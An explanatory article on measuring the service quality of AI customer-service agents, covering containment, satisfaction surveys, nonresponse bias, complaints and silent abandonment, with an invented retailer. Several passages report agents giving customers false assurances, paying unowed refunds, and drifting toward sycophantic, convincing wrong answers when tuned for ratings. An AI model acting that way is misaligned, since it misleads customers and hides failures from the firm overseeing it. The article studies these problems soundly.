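# How to measure the quality of customer service given by AI agents

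## What counts as good service from an AI agent?

Customer service is the help that a company or public body gives to people who have questions about, or problems with, what it provides. AI agents are taking over a growing share of this work from employees. These agents are software built on a language model (a program trained on text to read and write language), and they can talk with customers and act for them, for example by issuing a refund. Organisations judge them by numbers such as satisfaction scores and the share of conversations that never reach an employee. These numbers are easy to collect, but how well they measure the quality of service depends on what good service means and when each number is recorded.

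The word "agent" distinguishes newer systems from older chatbots. Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), who describe the bank Nubank's agents in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, reserve the term for systems in which the language model chooses the next step. The model reasons about the request, calls a tool such as a delivery tracker, reads the result and continues until it finishes, fails or needs something more from the customer. In what they call a workflow, developers fix the order of the steps beforehand. An agent's freedom makes its service harder to check, because two customers with the same request may get different treatment and nobody can approve a script once and rely on it afterwards.

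### One conversation from start to finish

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests an AI agent as it serves the customers of an imaginary online shop, with a second language model playing the customer. The agent's rulebook shows roughly what the work involves. Suppose a customer wants to return a water bottle. The agent must first identify the customer by email address, or by name and postcode, even if the customer has already supplied a user number. It then reads the account to find the order and its status. Next, it checks the request against the shop's policy, which allows returns only of delivered orders and refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. Before it changes anything, the agent must list the details and wait for an explicit yes. It then enters the return in the shop's database and, if nothing else remains, closes the conversation. If the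 request lies outside its powers, it transfers the customer to an employee, which is known as escalation.

Nubank's agent for missing bank cards follows similar steps with real customers. According to Gupta and colleagues, it checks the tracking data against the expected delivery date and asks questions that depend on the type of address, such as whether there is a concierge or a post-office box. If the old card does not turn up, it offers a new one. It hands over to an employee when the case falls outside its routines, when it cannot retrieve the data it needs, or when it has low confidence in its reply.

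A customer's problem is often still unresolved when the conversation ends. In the imaginary shop, a customer who cancels an order paid for by card waits five to seven business days for the refund. When Nubank's agent reissues a card, the customer still has to wait for it to arrive.

### The parts of quality

*Managing Customer Experience and Improving Service Delivery* (2024), guidance from the US Office of Management and Budget to federal agencies, lists ease, speed, transparency, equity, humanity and effectiveness among the things that matter in a service. For an AI agent, it helps to separate five parts of good service: a correct answer, a solved problem, little effort for the customer, promises that the firm keeps, and equal treatment of customers with the same problem. Any one of these can be missing when the others are present.

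An AI agent can be polite and still cost a customer money by giving a wrong answer. Suppose a customer asks whether it is too late to return shoes bought 40 days ago. The shop allows 60 days, but the agent warmly replies that the limit is 30 and apologises for the disappointment. The customer thanks it and leaves without the refund they could have had. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority gives a similar example in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), which warns of an agent that does not always take a firm's extended returns policy into account. It holds the firm responsible for what its agent does, just as for what an employee does. Ordinary quality checks can miss the error. The scoring guide in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) lists two signs of a resolved issue: the agent gives a resolution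 or full clarification by the end of the call, and the customer acknowledges it with a word such as "okay" or "thanks". The conversation about the shoes could meet both criteria if the reviewer did not check the returns policy.

A correct answer can also fail to solve the customer's problem. If a customer asks about a missing parcel and the agent accurately reports that the courier has marked it as delivered, the customer still has no parcel. This is why Nubank's routine has the agent go beyond the tracking data, ask about the address and offer a new card.

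Good service also depends on how much effort the customer has to make. *CirrusBench* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,500 test tasks built from real support tickets of a cloud-computing service. It treats a correct solution that arrives after a long and tedious exchange as a failure from the customer's point of view, so it scores efficiency and waiting time separately from correctness. But a short conversation doesn't always mean less effort for the customer. The agents tested tended to end conversations too early and skip necessary clarifying questions, and a customer who gets a quick but incomplete answer may have to come back for the rest.

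An agent also makes commitments on the firm's behalf. *Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026) has language models build support agents from a company's scattered documents, then tests those agents on simulated customers. In one experiment, the researchers deleted the rule that named the team responsible for a certain kind of request. The agents should then have left the team blank or passed the case to a person. Those from six of the seven builders failed every one of these tickets. They sent the request to a team that appeared only in a retired note and assured the customer that it was on its way. A customer could not tell from such a conversation that anything was wrong, and would find out only when nobody replied.

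In the same experiments, agents made errors in the customer's favour. When customers politely asked for an exception, for instance to a 72-hour cancellation rule, roughly nine in ten agents paid out money that the firm did not owe, even when they had the relevant rule. Such generosity is hard to call good service because it is unfair to customers who read the rule, accepted it and got nothing.

An agent can also treat customers unequally when no one has asked for a favour. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, use the term "quality-of-service harm" for a system that does not work equally well for different people. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, measured such a harm by asking people in the United States to complete retail service tasks with an agent built on GPT-4o. The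 agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these success rates are out of date, but the gap is a reason to measure newer agents' success rates separately for different groups of customers.

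### Satisfaction and savings

Customer satisfaction is worth measuring, because customers are best placed to judge how much effort the service took and whether they were treated with respect, but it is different from quality. In *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), three people read 150 conversations between AI agents and simulated customers without knowing whether the agent had completed the task. Of the conversations they rated as satisfying, 57.5% had failed, compared with 57.3% of the whole sample, so a good rating carried practically no information about success. The sample contained more failures than the usual mix of tasks, and the readers had no money at stake, so the result does not give the error of a real customer survey, but it does show that a failed conversation can read as well as a successful one.

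The reverse happens too. *What sentiment analysis can't see* (Potteiger, 2026) opens with a customer who writes civil messages about a refund that will not go through, thanks the agent, and then gives the lowest rating because the process was "too convoluted". *PersonaCUABench* (2026) reports figures for both directions, though it tested agents that operate websites for simulated users, not customer service agents. Only 62.7% of 646 fully successful tasks earned the top rating. Of 800 failed tasks, the users at first believed 56% were done, and they still believed this of 27% after the website's actual state was verified. This may be partly because people want different things from the same request. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave identical cases to simulated users with different needs, in customer service and other fields, and found that an agent could do well on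 the task without meeting the needs the user expressed.

Savings are a third quantity. Every conversation that stays with the agent saves the firm an employee's time, whether the customer got help or gave up. Gupta and colleagues note that a firm can usually raise satisfaction by automating less, sending hard cases and frustrated customers to employees and leaving the easy ones to the agent. The agent's scores then improve even though the agent hasn't changed.

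Spending more on each customer also doesn't guarantee better service. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models on complaints from simulated customers. An AI judge (a language model that scores conversations against written criteria) separately rated how the agent treated the customer, how it ran the process and how fitting the outcome was. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored slightly higher than GPT-5 while offering 15.2% less in goodwill payments. Qwen3-32B scored lower than both and offered the most of all seven, 40.2% more than DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Agents often offered compensation before they had understood the complaint. All seven scored higher on the outcome than on treatment or process, which is evidence against the idea that AI agents always treat customers well and fail only on accuracy.

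### The measures and their moments

A customer's case starts with a problem, continues through a conversation, and ends in an outcome that may come days or weeks later. Each common measure of service quality covers one point in that sequence.

| Measure | What it records | Point in the case |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation rate | The share of conversations that the AI agent transfers to an employee | During the conversation |
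| Abandonment | Customers' departure before the problem is solved, whether or not the system records it | During the conversation or at its end |
| Containment rate | The share of conversations that end without reaching an employee, whatever the reason | End of the conversation |
| Resolution rate | The share of conversations counted as solving the problem, under a definition that the firm must state | End of the conversation or later, depending on the definition |
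| AI judge's score | A language model's rating of the conversation against written criteria | After the conversation, from its transcript |
| Satisfaction score (CSAT) | The average rating, or the share of good ratings, in a survey | Usually soon after the conversation |
| Transactional Net Promoter Score (tNPS) | The share of enthusiastic answers minus the share of negative ones to "would you recommend us?" | Just after the conversation |
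| Repeat-contact rate | The share of customers who return about the same problem within a set period | Days or weeks later |
| Complaints | Objections that customers take the trouble to make, to the firm or to an outside body | Any time after something goes wrong |

With two other methods, the investigator can choose how long to follow a case. In mystery shopping, a tester poses as an ordinary customer with a prepared problem and scores what happens. In a randomised comparison, the firm randomly assigns customers to different versions of the service and compares the results.

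Measures cluster near the end of the conversation because that is where the data are. AWS's *AI agent metrics*, a page of documentation for Amazon's contact-centre software, defines a handoff rate, an average number of conversational turns and a "goal success rate", for which a language model reads the full session record and decides whether the agent met the customer's main objective. It also defines a completeness score, which credits only the replies that the agent gives before the customer's next message. All four are based on the conversation alone, so they would be the same whether or not a refund that the agent requested correctly ever reached the customer's bank. Surveys come a little later, but many customers do not answer them, and firms disagree about what a resolution rate should count.

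### An invented retailer

An example with known outcomes lets us compare these measures with what actually happened. The retailer below and all its numbers are invented. The numbers are round to keep the arithmetic easy and are not estimates of how real agents perform.

The retailer's AI agent opens 100,000 conversations a month. Of these, 30,000 go on to employees and 70,000 end with the agent. The 70,000 divide as follows:

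| True outcome of conversations that end with the agent | Number | Share of the 70,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Problem solved | 50,000 | 71.4% |
| Customer gives up | 12,000 | 17.1% |
| Customer leaves believing a wrong answer | 8,000 | 11.4% |

The containment rate is 70,000 out of 100,000 conversations, or 70%. The agent solved the problem in 50,000 of the 70,000 contained conversations, or 71.4%. The two percentages measure different things and are close only by coincidence. The agent solved the problem in half of all 100,000 conversations.

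Of the 20,000 customers without a solution, the 12,000 who gave up know that they still have a problem, and some of them will call again, complain or shop elsewhere. The other 8,000, like the customer with the shoes, don't know that their answer was wrong. They may have thanked the agent and may rate it highly, and many have no reason to come back until they learn of the error from another source. The containment rate doesn't distinguish either group from customers whose problems were solved. It would be 70% whether the agent had solved all 70,000 of these problems or none of them.

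## What do satisfaction scores leave out?

Many firms send customers a short survey after each conversation to ask whether they were helped. At the invented retailer, a survey could identify the 12,000 customers who gave up, which the containment rate cannot do, but only if those customers answered. Few customers answer these surveys, and those who do tend to be happier than the rest. Even if every customer answered, the scores would miss mistakes that customers had not noticed.

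### How firms calculate the scores

To get a satisfaction score (CSAT), a firm asks customers a question such as "Were you satisfied with the help you received?" (an example from Gupta and colleagues) and offers a scale, often from 1 to 5. It can then report the average rating, the share of customers who gave a 4 or 5, or only the share who gave a 5. These results can differ widely. Potteiger studied 70,450 support conversations at an online fundraising platform. Customers had rated 3,911 of them, giving 2,755 a 5 and only 355 a 3 or lower. The platform could truthfully report that 70% of customers were satisfied, counting only the 5s, or 91%, counting the 4s as well.

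To calculate the transactional Net Promoter Score (tNPS), a firm asks customers right after a contact how likely they are to recommend it, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. Customers who answer 9 or 10 are promoters, those who answer 0 to 6 are detractors, and those who answer 7 or 8 are neither. The score is the percentage of promoters minus the percentage of detractors, so a score of 50 can mean 60% promoters and 10% detractors, or 50% promoters and no detractors. The score doesn't change if a customer's answer improves from 0 to 6, but it rises if the answer improves from 6 to 7. Firms that use both AI agents and employees also have to decide which of them each answer rates. Nubank calculates a separate tNPS for each.

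### Who answers

Customers rated fewer than 6% of the conversations at the fundraising platform. The share was about the same at a consumer-goods firm studied by Hong and Potteiger (2026) in *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*. They used a language model, GPT-4.1, to estimate customer satisfaction from 1 to 5 in all 8,880 of the firm's support conversations from one month. The estimates averaged 3.62 for the 537 conversations with a rating and 2.91 for the 8,343 without one. By the model's estimates, customers who left no rating had also worked harder to get help.

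That gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The estimates correlated at 0.65 with the ratings customers gave in the chat, but nobody could check them for customers who gave no rating. Most of the ratings came from inside an automated chat, whereas the full set also included phone calls to employees, so some of the gap may come from the difference between channels. Hong and Potteiger also work for the company whose software did the scoring.

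Nonresponse bias, the error that arises when customers who answer differ from those who do not, has a simple formula. Give each customer a chance of answering, *p*, and a rating, *y*, that they would give if they did answer. A customer with a 12% chance of answering is four times as likely to appear in the results as one with a 3% chance. In a large survey, the respondents' mean is therefore the average of *p* × *y* divided by the average of *p*, written *p̄*. The average of *p* × *y* equals *p̄* times the true mean rating, plus the covariance of *p* and *y*. Dividing by *p̄* and subtracting the true mean leaves the bias:

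**Bias of the respondents' mean = Cov(*p*, *y*) / *p̄***

The bias equals the covariance between a customer's chance of answering and their rating, divided by the average chance of answering. Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. Here it is positive if satisfied customers are more likely to answer, negative if angry customers are, and zero if answering is unrelated to satisfaction.

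Suppose the retailer surveys the 70,000 customers whose conversations ended with the AI agent. Among customers whose problem the agent solved and those who left believing a wrong answer, 12% respond, and 90% of those respondents are satisfied. Among customers who gave up, 3% respond, and 10% of those respondents are satisfied.

| Group | Customers | Answers received | Satisfied among answers | Satisfied if everyone answered |
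|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved or wrongly reassured | 58,000 | 6,960 | 6,264 | 52,200 |
| Gave up | 12,000 | 360 | 36 | 1,200 |
| Total | 70,000 | 7,320 | 6,300 (86%) | 53,400 (76%) |

The retailer sees a satisfaction score of 86%, but a survey of everyone would have given 76%. The difference matches the formula, which divides the covariance (0.0102) by the average chance of answering (0.1046) to give a bias of 0.098, or 9.8 percentage points. Customers who gave up account for 17% of the 70,000 but only 5% of the answers.

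The score is biased because satisfied and dissatisfied customers differ in how likely they are to answer, not because the response rate is only 10.5%. If every customer became five times as likely to answer, the response rate would rise to 52%, but the score would still be 86% because the covariance and the average chance of answering would both grow fivefold. If instead all customers had the same 3% chance of answering, the response rate would fall to 3% and the bias would disappear, leaving only random error. Groves and Peytcheva (2008) pooled 59 studies that had some way of estimating nonresponse bias, such as records on the people who had not answered, and found that the response rate alone was a poor guide to the size of the bias.

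The bias can also run in the other direction. If the retailer's customers who gave up were angry enough that 24% of them answered the survey, it would give 67%, below the true 76%. Evidence is needed to tell which pattern holds in a given service, and the best evidence comes from medicine.

Mazor, Clauser and colleagues (2002), in *A demonstration of the impact of response bias*, examined patients' ratings of family doctors and general internists in a US health maintenance organisation. Doctors with higher average ratings also had higher response rates. Perneger, Peytremann-Bridevaux and Combescure (2020), in *Patient satisfaction and survey response in 717 hospital surveys in Switzerland*, cite a correlation of 0.52 across 80 primary care practices in Massachusetts, apparently from the same work. Mazor and colleagues then simulated similar ratings, made the chance of responding depend on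 satisfaction, and compared the biased samples with unbiased ones. The bias inflated satisfaction scores overall, and most of all for the doctors with the least satisfied patients.

The Swiss study covered 350,972 patients at 164 hospitals, of whom 166,014 answered. It found a correlation of 0.61 between a survey's average score and its response rate. Perneger and colleagues then estimated how a patient's chance of answering varies with satisfaction by finding the single curve that best reproduced the response rates of all 717 surveys. If the curve puts the chance at 40% for patients who score their care at 8 out of 10, for example, four answers of 8 represent ten patients. The best curve was J-shaped. About 70% of the most satisfied patients answered, compared with about 20% of those with middling scores, and the least satisfied were only slightly more likely to answer than the middling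 group. As a result, every hospital's score was too high, and the worst hospitals' scores were inflated the most.

Hospital patients may answer out of gratitude, unlike users of a shop's chat window, so the exact curve may not apply to customer service. The compression at the bottom still seems likely to apply. If dissatisfied customers stay silent, satisfaction scores will understate the gap between a poor AI agent and a good one.

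### Bounding the error and reducing it

A firm can work out how wrong its score could be without assuming anything about the customers who did not answer. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao in which customers rated 17% of chats, with a mean of 3.57 out of 5. The mean for all chats would be 0.17 × 3.57 + 0.83 × 1, or about 1.4, if every unrated chat deserved a 1, and about 4.8 if every unrated chat deserved a 5. Based on the ratings alone, the true mean could be anywhere in that range, which covers most of the scale. For the retailer, the same calculation puts the true share of satisfied customers between 9% and 98.5%.

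The extremes are implausible, but any narrower range depends on an assumption about the customers who did not answer. Fred Reichheld and Rob Markey, consultants who popularised the Net Promoter Score, give an example in Forbes in which a fifth of customers answer and give a score of 50. The purchases of the rest suggest a score of minus 40, so the true figure for all customers is minus 22. For firms that cannot study their nonresponders, Reichheld and Markey suggest counting them all as detractors, or half as detractors and half as neutral. At the retailer, either rule would make the estimate less accurate, because 75% of the customers who did not answer were satisfied.

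Surveys can also affect what customers buy, which makes it harder to infer silent customers' views from their purchases. *The Impact of Survey Participation on Subsequent Customer Behavior* used data from a US car-servicing firm that surveyed one group of customers and not another, and concluded that taking part in a survey raised later purchases. Customers who did not answer may therefore spend less partly because they did not take part.

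Many survey analysts correct for nonresponse by weighting. If young customers answer half as often as old ones, each young customer's answer counts double. This works when the young customers who answer resemble those who don't. It can fail when satisfaction affects who answers, and *How many federal employees are not satisfied?* (2025) shows that weighting can even add bias. Suppose dissatisfied supervisors are especially keen to answer a staff survey and dissatisfied junior staff are especially reluctant. Adjusting the share of supervisors corrects neither tendency. The paper proposes using the order in which answers arrive. Perneger and colleagues found that patients who answer only after a reminder report lower satisfaction than those who answer at once, which makes this approach plausible.

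Contacting people who didn't answer a survey is more reliable than weighting the answers of those who did. Fowler, Gallagher and Stringfellow (2002) telephoned health plan members who had not returned a postal survey. Their answers differed significantly from the postal answers on 13 of 36 questions about their care, and weighting the postal answers could not reproduce the combined results of the postal and telephone surveys. A firm could do something similar by phoning a few hundred randomly chosen customers who ignored its survey. Some will not pick up, but the firm will learn something about the group that makes up most of its customers.

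### What a full response would not cure

If every customer answered the survey, the retailer's score would be 76%, still above the 71% of customers whose problems the agent solved. The two groups also overlap less than the percentages suggest. The 53,400 satisfied customers include 7,200 who believe a wrong answer and 1,200 who gave up but don't blame the agent. Another 5,000 customers are dissatisfied even though the agent solved their problems.

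Wrong answers that customers believe can also hide a decline in the service. If 6,000 more customers left with a wrong answer instead of a correct one, the share of solved problems would fall from 71% to 63%. The satisfaction score would stay the same, whether 10% of customers answered the survey or all of them did. Delaying the survey would help only with errors that customers discover in the meantime.

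Customers may also rate a chat before they can know whether the firm will keep its promises. Hong and Potteiger read the 83 chats in which the model's estimate and the customer's rating differed by at least two points. In 44 of them the customer's rating was higher than the estimate, and in 29 of those 44 the problem was still open when the chat ended. One customer reported that a large bag was missing from a delivery. The assistant couldn't fix this but took down the details, and the customer gave it a 5. Another, whose free sample had not come, got a case number and a promise of a reply within two working days, and also gave a 5. These are fair ratings of how the assistant handled the conversation, which was all the customers could judge at that point.

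Ratings also reflect things the agent doesn't control. A customer who learns that the returns period ended yesterday may give a low score to an agent that explained the rule correctly and kindly. At the consumer-goods firm, GPT-4.1 identified a main cause of satisfaction or dissatisfaction with high confidence in 8,144 conversations. It picked product quality in 8% of them, policy or compensation in 1%, and whether the problem was resolved in 25%. These shares probably vary by business, and might be very different at a bank that refuses loans or an airline that refuses refunds.

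Asking separate questions about the agent, the outcome and the policy helps somewhat, but people who are pleased with one thing tend to rate the others higher too. The Swiss patients were asked whether they would return to the hospital, how good the care was, how well doctors and nurses answered questions, and whether staff treated them with respect. The correlations between pairs of these ratings ranged from 0.51 to 0.78.

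People also differ in how they use a rating scale. An American carmaker surveyed people who had owned one of its cars for 33 months, and researchers writing in 2001 matched 100,040 of their ratings with the make each owner bought next. Women gave slightly higher ratings than men (4.28 against 4.18 out of 5), but at any given rating they were also more likely to buy the same make again. At the same rating, owners with a university degree were less likely to do so than owners with no more than a high-school education. In a group of 3,815 single, childless women in the suburbs, every owner bought the same make again, whatever her rating. The researchers chose that group after looking at their graphs, so its extreme result is less surprising, but the broader differences came from the full sample.

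Loyalty to a make of car doesn't show how satisfied an owner felt, but these results make it risky to treat a 4 from one group as equal to a 4 from another. If an AI agent mostly serves younger customers while older ones phone an employee, the agent's and employees' average scores can differ even when the service is equally good. An average also treats every step on the scale as the same size, yet among the car owners, the difference in repeat purchases was much larger between those who gave a 4 and a 5 than between those who gave a 3 and a 4. Customers who expect little from a chatbot may also be easily pleased.

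A score may also be high because staff asked for high marks or because unhappy customers were never surveyed. Reichheld and Markey describe car dealers' staff begging customers for top marks, and employees elsewhere altering unhappy customers' phone numbers so surveyors could not reach them. The car-rental firm Enterprise made such tricks grounds for dismissal. An AI agent can distort scores in the same way without anyone intending it. If it offers the survey only after the customer confirms that there is nothing else to discuss, customers who close the window in frustration never see it. At the retailer, losing the 360 answers from customers who gave up would raise the score from 86% to 90%.

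### When the agent learns from the score

The retailer's score would also reach 90% if the agent's wrong answers were convincing enough that all 12,000 customers who now give up believed them. The agent would solve no more problems than it does now, and those customers would be worse off because they would stop looking for help. This could happen without anyone planning it if the firm repeatedly adjusted the agent and kept the changes that earned better ratings.

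Developers have seen a similar effect in general-purpose AI assistants, which they train partly on people's judgements of which answer is better. *Position* (2026), a paper on training language models for users' well-being, argues that when people reward affirmation, models learn to confuse emotional support with agreement. It cites OpenAI, which withdrew updates that had made its models too flattering. This tendency to agree and flatter is called sycophancy. According to *Institutional AI* (2026), sycophancy is hard to detect because an agreeable answer looks cooperative and kind, so it passes the usual tests of helpfulness.

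*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) compared models before and after training that made them warmer. The warmer versions gave wrong answers more often, by 7.6 percentage points on the original questions and by 11.0 points when the user had stated a belief. Customers often state a belief too, as when one writes "I'm sure I'm still within the returns period" and hopes the agent will agree. The researchers trained the models for warmth and did not use customers' ratings, so the experiment shows that making a model more pleasing can make it less accurate, but not how far satisfaction scores would push a support agent in that direction.

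A firm can run this risk without retraining a model. If a team rewrites the agent's instructions every week and keeps the version with the best CSAT, it is also selecting for whatever pleases customers. Some of the resulting changes will be good, such as clearer explanations and fewer repeated questions. Others may resemble the unowed refunds that agents gave polite customers in the experiments by Devanathan and colleagues, and those refunds would presumably have earned high ratings. Nubank partly guards against this by trying a new version on customers only after it has matched or beaten the current one in tests scored by AI judges, and by then looking at other measures alongside tNPS. How well this works depends on how well the tests catch wrong answers.

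### Why firms should still ask

Despite these faults, a rating is the only direct measure of how the customer felt. Customers also notice failures that a reader of the transcript can miss. In 39 of the 83 chats that Hong and Potteiger read, the model estimated a much higher rating than the customer gave, and in 23 of those the assistant was fluent and courteous but left the task partly undone. One customer asked where to buy a 1.8 kg pack of a product and gave a rating of 1 after the assistant kept offering general guidance, while the model estimated a 4. Written comments can explain a rating, but only 2.2% of conversations at the fundraising platform had one.

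Scores can also reveal change over time, even when their level is wrong. If the same kinds of customers answer this month as last month, much of the bias is the same in both months, so the difference between the scores is still informative. The Swiss hospital data show that the bias leaves rankings largely unchanged if response patterns are stable. Observed scores correlated at 0.98 with the scores that Perneger and colleagues calculated for all patients. Their calculation assumed that one response curve applied to every survey, so the result is not evidence that response patterns are stable.

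A survey can understate a decline even when response patterns are stable. Suppose the retailer's agent gets worse, so that 6,000 customers whose problems it would have solved give up instead. If every customer answered the survey, satisfaction would fall by about seven points, from 76% to 69%. The actual score would fall by little more than two points, from 86% to 84%, because most of the newly unhappy customers would not answer. A manager could easily mistake that drop for noise. The response rate would also fall, from 10.5% to 9.7%, which is a reason to publish it next to the score and to investigate a drop in either.

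Comparisons between two versions of an agent need the same care. In the Taobao experiment, response rates stayed stable and were similar for the two groups of employees, which makes their ratings easier to compare. Satisfied customers could still have been more likely to respond in one group than in the other, though a difference in response rates would have been a clear warning. A firm can make its own comparisons more reliable by keeping the survey's wording, scale and timing fixed, and by sending it to every customer, including those who left the conversation without saying goodbye.

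## How many badly served customers never complain?

Complaints avoid one weakness of surveys, because customers make them without being asked, often in detail and about the failures that hurt most. But a firm hears only from customers who noticed a problem, found somewhere to report it and thought the effort worthwhile. Judging the service by complaints alone is a form of survivorship bias, which means drawing conclusions about a whole group from only the members who remain visible.

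*Consumer Response to Unsatisfactory Purchases* (Best and Andreasen, 1977) divides a complaint into stages that begin with perceiving a problem and then voicing it. At the invented retailer, the 8,000 customers who believe a wrong answer don't perceive a problem, so none of them complain. Suppose that 5% of the 12,000 who gave up complain. The retailer then receives 600 complaints a month and has 20,000 badly served customers, or about 33 for each complaint. The number of complaints is the number of customers who know they have a problem multiplied by the share of them who complain, but the retailer sees only the number of complaints.

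### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described the choice these customers face. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain in the hope of improving things, which he called voice. When customers leave, the firm loses money and doesn't learn what went wrong. It can learn that from complaints, but complaining takes customers more effort than leaving and may achieve nothing. Customers who feel attached to a firm tend to put off leaving and complain first.

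The theory predicts that when an AI agent makes complaining harder, for instance by answering every complaint with another help article, fewer customers will complain and more will leave, provided they have somewhere else to go. If the share of the retailer's 12,000 who complain fell from 5% to 2%, complaints would drop from 600 to 240 a month, even though just as many people gave up. A manager who tracked only complaints would think service had improved, and lost sales might reveal the mistake months later. A tax office would not have even that signal, because taxpayers cannot go elsewhere.

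Complaining without getting a satisfactory response may itself make customers more likely to leave. *When Will We Ever Learn* (Grainer, Broetzmann and Beinhacker, 2017) describes a 1976 survey for the White House, in which interviewers visited 2,513 American households. Brand loyalty was about 9 percentage points higher among customers who were dissatisfied with the response to their complaint than among those who had a problem but didn't complain. In the *2020 National Customer Rage Study* (2020), a successor survey by the consultancy Customer Care Measurement & Consulting, it was 22 points lower. The later survey offered slightly different answers to the satisfaction question, and people who complain may be angrier to begin with, so the failed complaint may not account for the whole difference.

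### The share who complain

The research firm TARP ran the 1976 survey. *Consumer Relation Facts for Business*, a later fact sheet from the Office of Consumer Affairs, credits TARP with the claim that for every complaint to a company's headquarters, another 26 customers have problems. That would mean fewer than 4% of customers with problems complain. But the claim covers only complaints that reach headquarters, so a customer who complained only to a shop assistant would count as not having complained.

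CCMC got a very different result in February 2020, when it surveyed a panel of 1,026 American households online about the most serious problem they'd had with any product or service in the past 12 months. Two-thirds had had a problem, and 72% of those had complained. CCMC's public summary of the *2025 National Customer Rage Study* (2025) puts the share with a problem at 77%, but gives no new figure for how many complained. The 2025 survey had 1,000 respondents, according to AZ Big Media's *Customer rage hits record levels, ASU research shows*.

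Surveys of individual firms' customers find lower complaint rates. *Quantifying Service Impact in Multiple Countries* (Goodman and Hatanaka, 2017) reports on surveys of customers of a Japanese utility, a US financial company and a Bolivian mobile operator, with more than 1,200 respondents each. The surveys asked customers which problems they had had in the last six months, which was the most serious, and whether they had complained about it. Only 22% to 41% had complained even once. For cheap packaged goods, the share could be as low as 10%, with fewer than 4% contacting the manufacturer.

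These figures may still overstate how many people complain. Response rates could be as low as 15%, and people who ignore surveys may well not complain either. Goodman and Hatanaka also give two different figures for the share who stayed silent in the American household surveys, "over 20 percent" in one place and about half in another.

A firm that uses one of these shares to estimate how many customers it served badly will get a different answer depending on which share it picks. The retailer would get the following estimates from its 600 complaints.

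| Borrowed figure | Share who complain | Customers with a problem, if 600 complained |
|---|---|---|
| CCMC, most serious problem in a year | 72% | 830 |
| Goodman and Hatanaka, highest of three firms | 41% | 1,460 |
| Goodman and Hatanaka, lowest of three firms | 22% | 2,730 |
| TARP, complaints to headquarters | 3.7% | 16,200 |

The true number is 12,000, or 20,000 including customers who don't know their answer was wrong. None of the shares borrowed from the surveys fits, partly because people complain more readily about the worst problem of their year than about an ordinary one. The surveys also define complaining broadly. CCMC counts live chat and email as ways to complain, so a customer who tells the retailer's agent about a broken kettle has already complained, whether or not they go on to complain about the agent.

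Not complaining is often a reasonable choice. Customers in the three firms' surveys said that complaining would do no good, that it was too much trouble, or that they feared conflict. In CCMC's 2020 survey, 58% of those who complained said they got nothing for it.

### Silent abandonment

Some customers give up before anyone helps them, yet the company records them as served. *Silent Abandonment in Text-Based Contact Centers* (Castellanos, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2025) studies customers who write to a company and leave before an employee replies, without closing the chat window. When an employee becomes free, the system assigns them the customer, the employee writes, and nobody replies. A customer who got a full answer and didn't say thank you produces the same timestamps. As far as the researchers know, all companies count both as served.

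The paper's first count included every customer who wrote while waiting and sent nothing after an employee took over. At 17 Western companies, these customers accounted for between 3% and 70% of conversations, with an average of 22%. These figures are upper limits on the share who abandon silently, because some of these customers did get help, though the paper's abstract presents the range as the share itself. Customers who visibly closed the chat while waiting accounted for between 0.1% and 10.1% of conversations.

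The researchers needed the text of the conversations to separate the two groups. Of 332,978 conversations at a US telecommunications company in one month of 2017, 24.4% were ambiguous. The researchers read 650 of these, chosen at random, and labelled each as served or abandoned. They then trained a statistical model on most of the labelled conversations, using the words that customers and employees wrote, how long the customer had waited and how long the employee had worked on the case. The model correctly classified 91 of 100 conversations that they had kept out of the training.

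The model classified 51.8% of the ambiguous conversations as abandoned, or 12.6% of all conversations. Adding the 5.1% who left visibly brings total abandonment to 17.7%, more than three times what the company believed. The true figure may be slightly lower, since the researchers had labelled only 47% of their random sample as abandoned. Customers who abandoned, including the silent ones, had waited 15.9 minutes on average, compared with the company's estimate of 7.3.

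All of these customers were waiting for human employees. An AI agent usually replies at once, so its customers tend to leave during a conversation rather than while waiting, but the record is just as ambiguous. If the agent explains how to reset a router and the customer doesn't reply, the router may be working or the customer may have given up. Automated phone menus pose the same difficulty, and Castellanos and colleagues cite an estimate that 17% of callers abandoned one such menu. A firm could train a similar model on its agent's conversations, but the people labelling the examples would often have to guess what happened after the last message.

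### Where the customers go

Many customers now take service problems to AI tools that the company doesn't run. The research firm Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 consumers and business customers in February and March 2026. They were about three times as likely to have used an outside tool, such as ChatGPT, as the company's own chatbot in their most recent service interaction. Use of outside tools had nearly doubled in a year, while use of company chatbots had not measurably changed since 2022. A customer who gives up on the company's agent and gets the answer from ChatGPT doesn't complain and has no reason to contact the company again.

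Bad experiences also change who uses the agent next time. Only 27% of customers told Gartner that they would try a chatbot again after a negative experience. If the retailer's 12,000 behaved that way, fewer than 3,300 would use the agent for their next problem. The agent's later customers would increasingly be people it had served well before, often with easy requests, so its scores could rise even if the agent did not improve. Survey answers only roughly predict what people will do, though, especially when a firm offers no other way to contact it.

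In the same survey, 87% called access to a human employee essential when companies use generative AI in customer service. Even so, *If GenAI provides support, customers want access to a human* (Davison, 2026) reports that half said the technology made their interactions easier. Among those unwilling to use it, the option of switching to a person was the most common thing that might change their minds. Customers can also use that option to complain, so a firm that hides it loses goodwill and information about bad service.

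### What complaints can reveal

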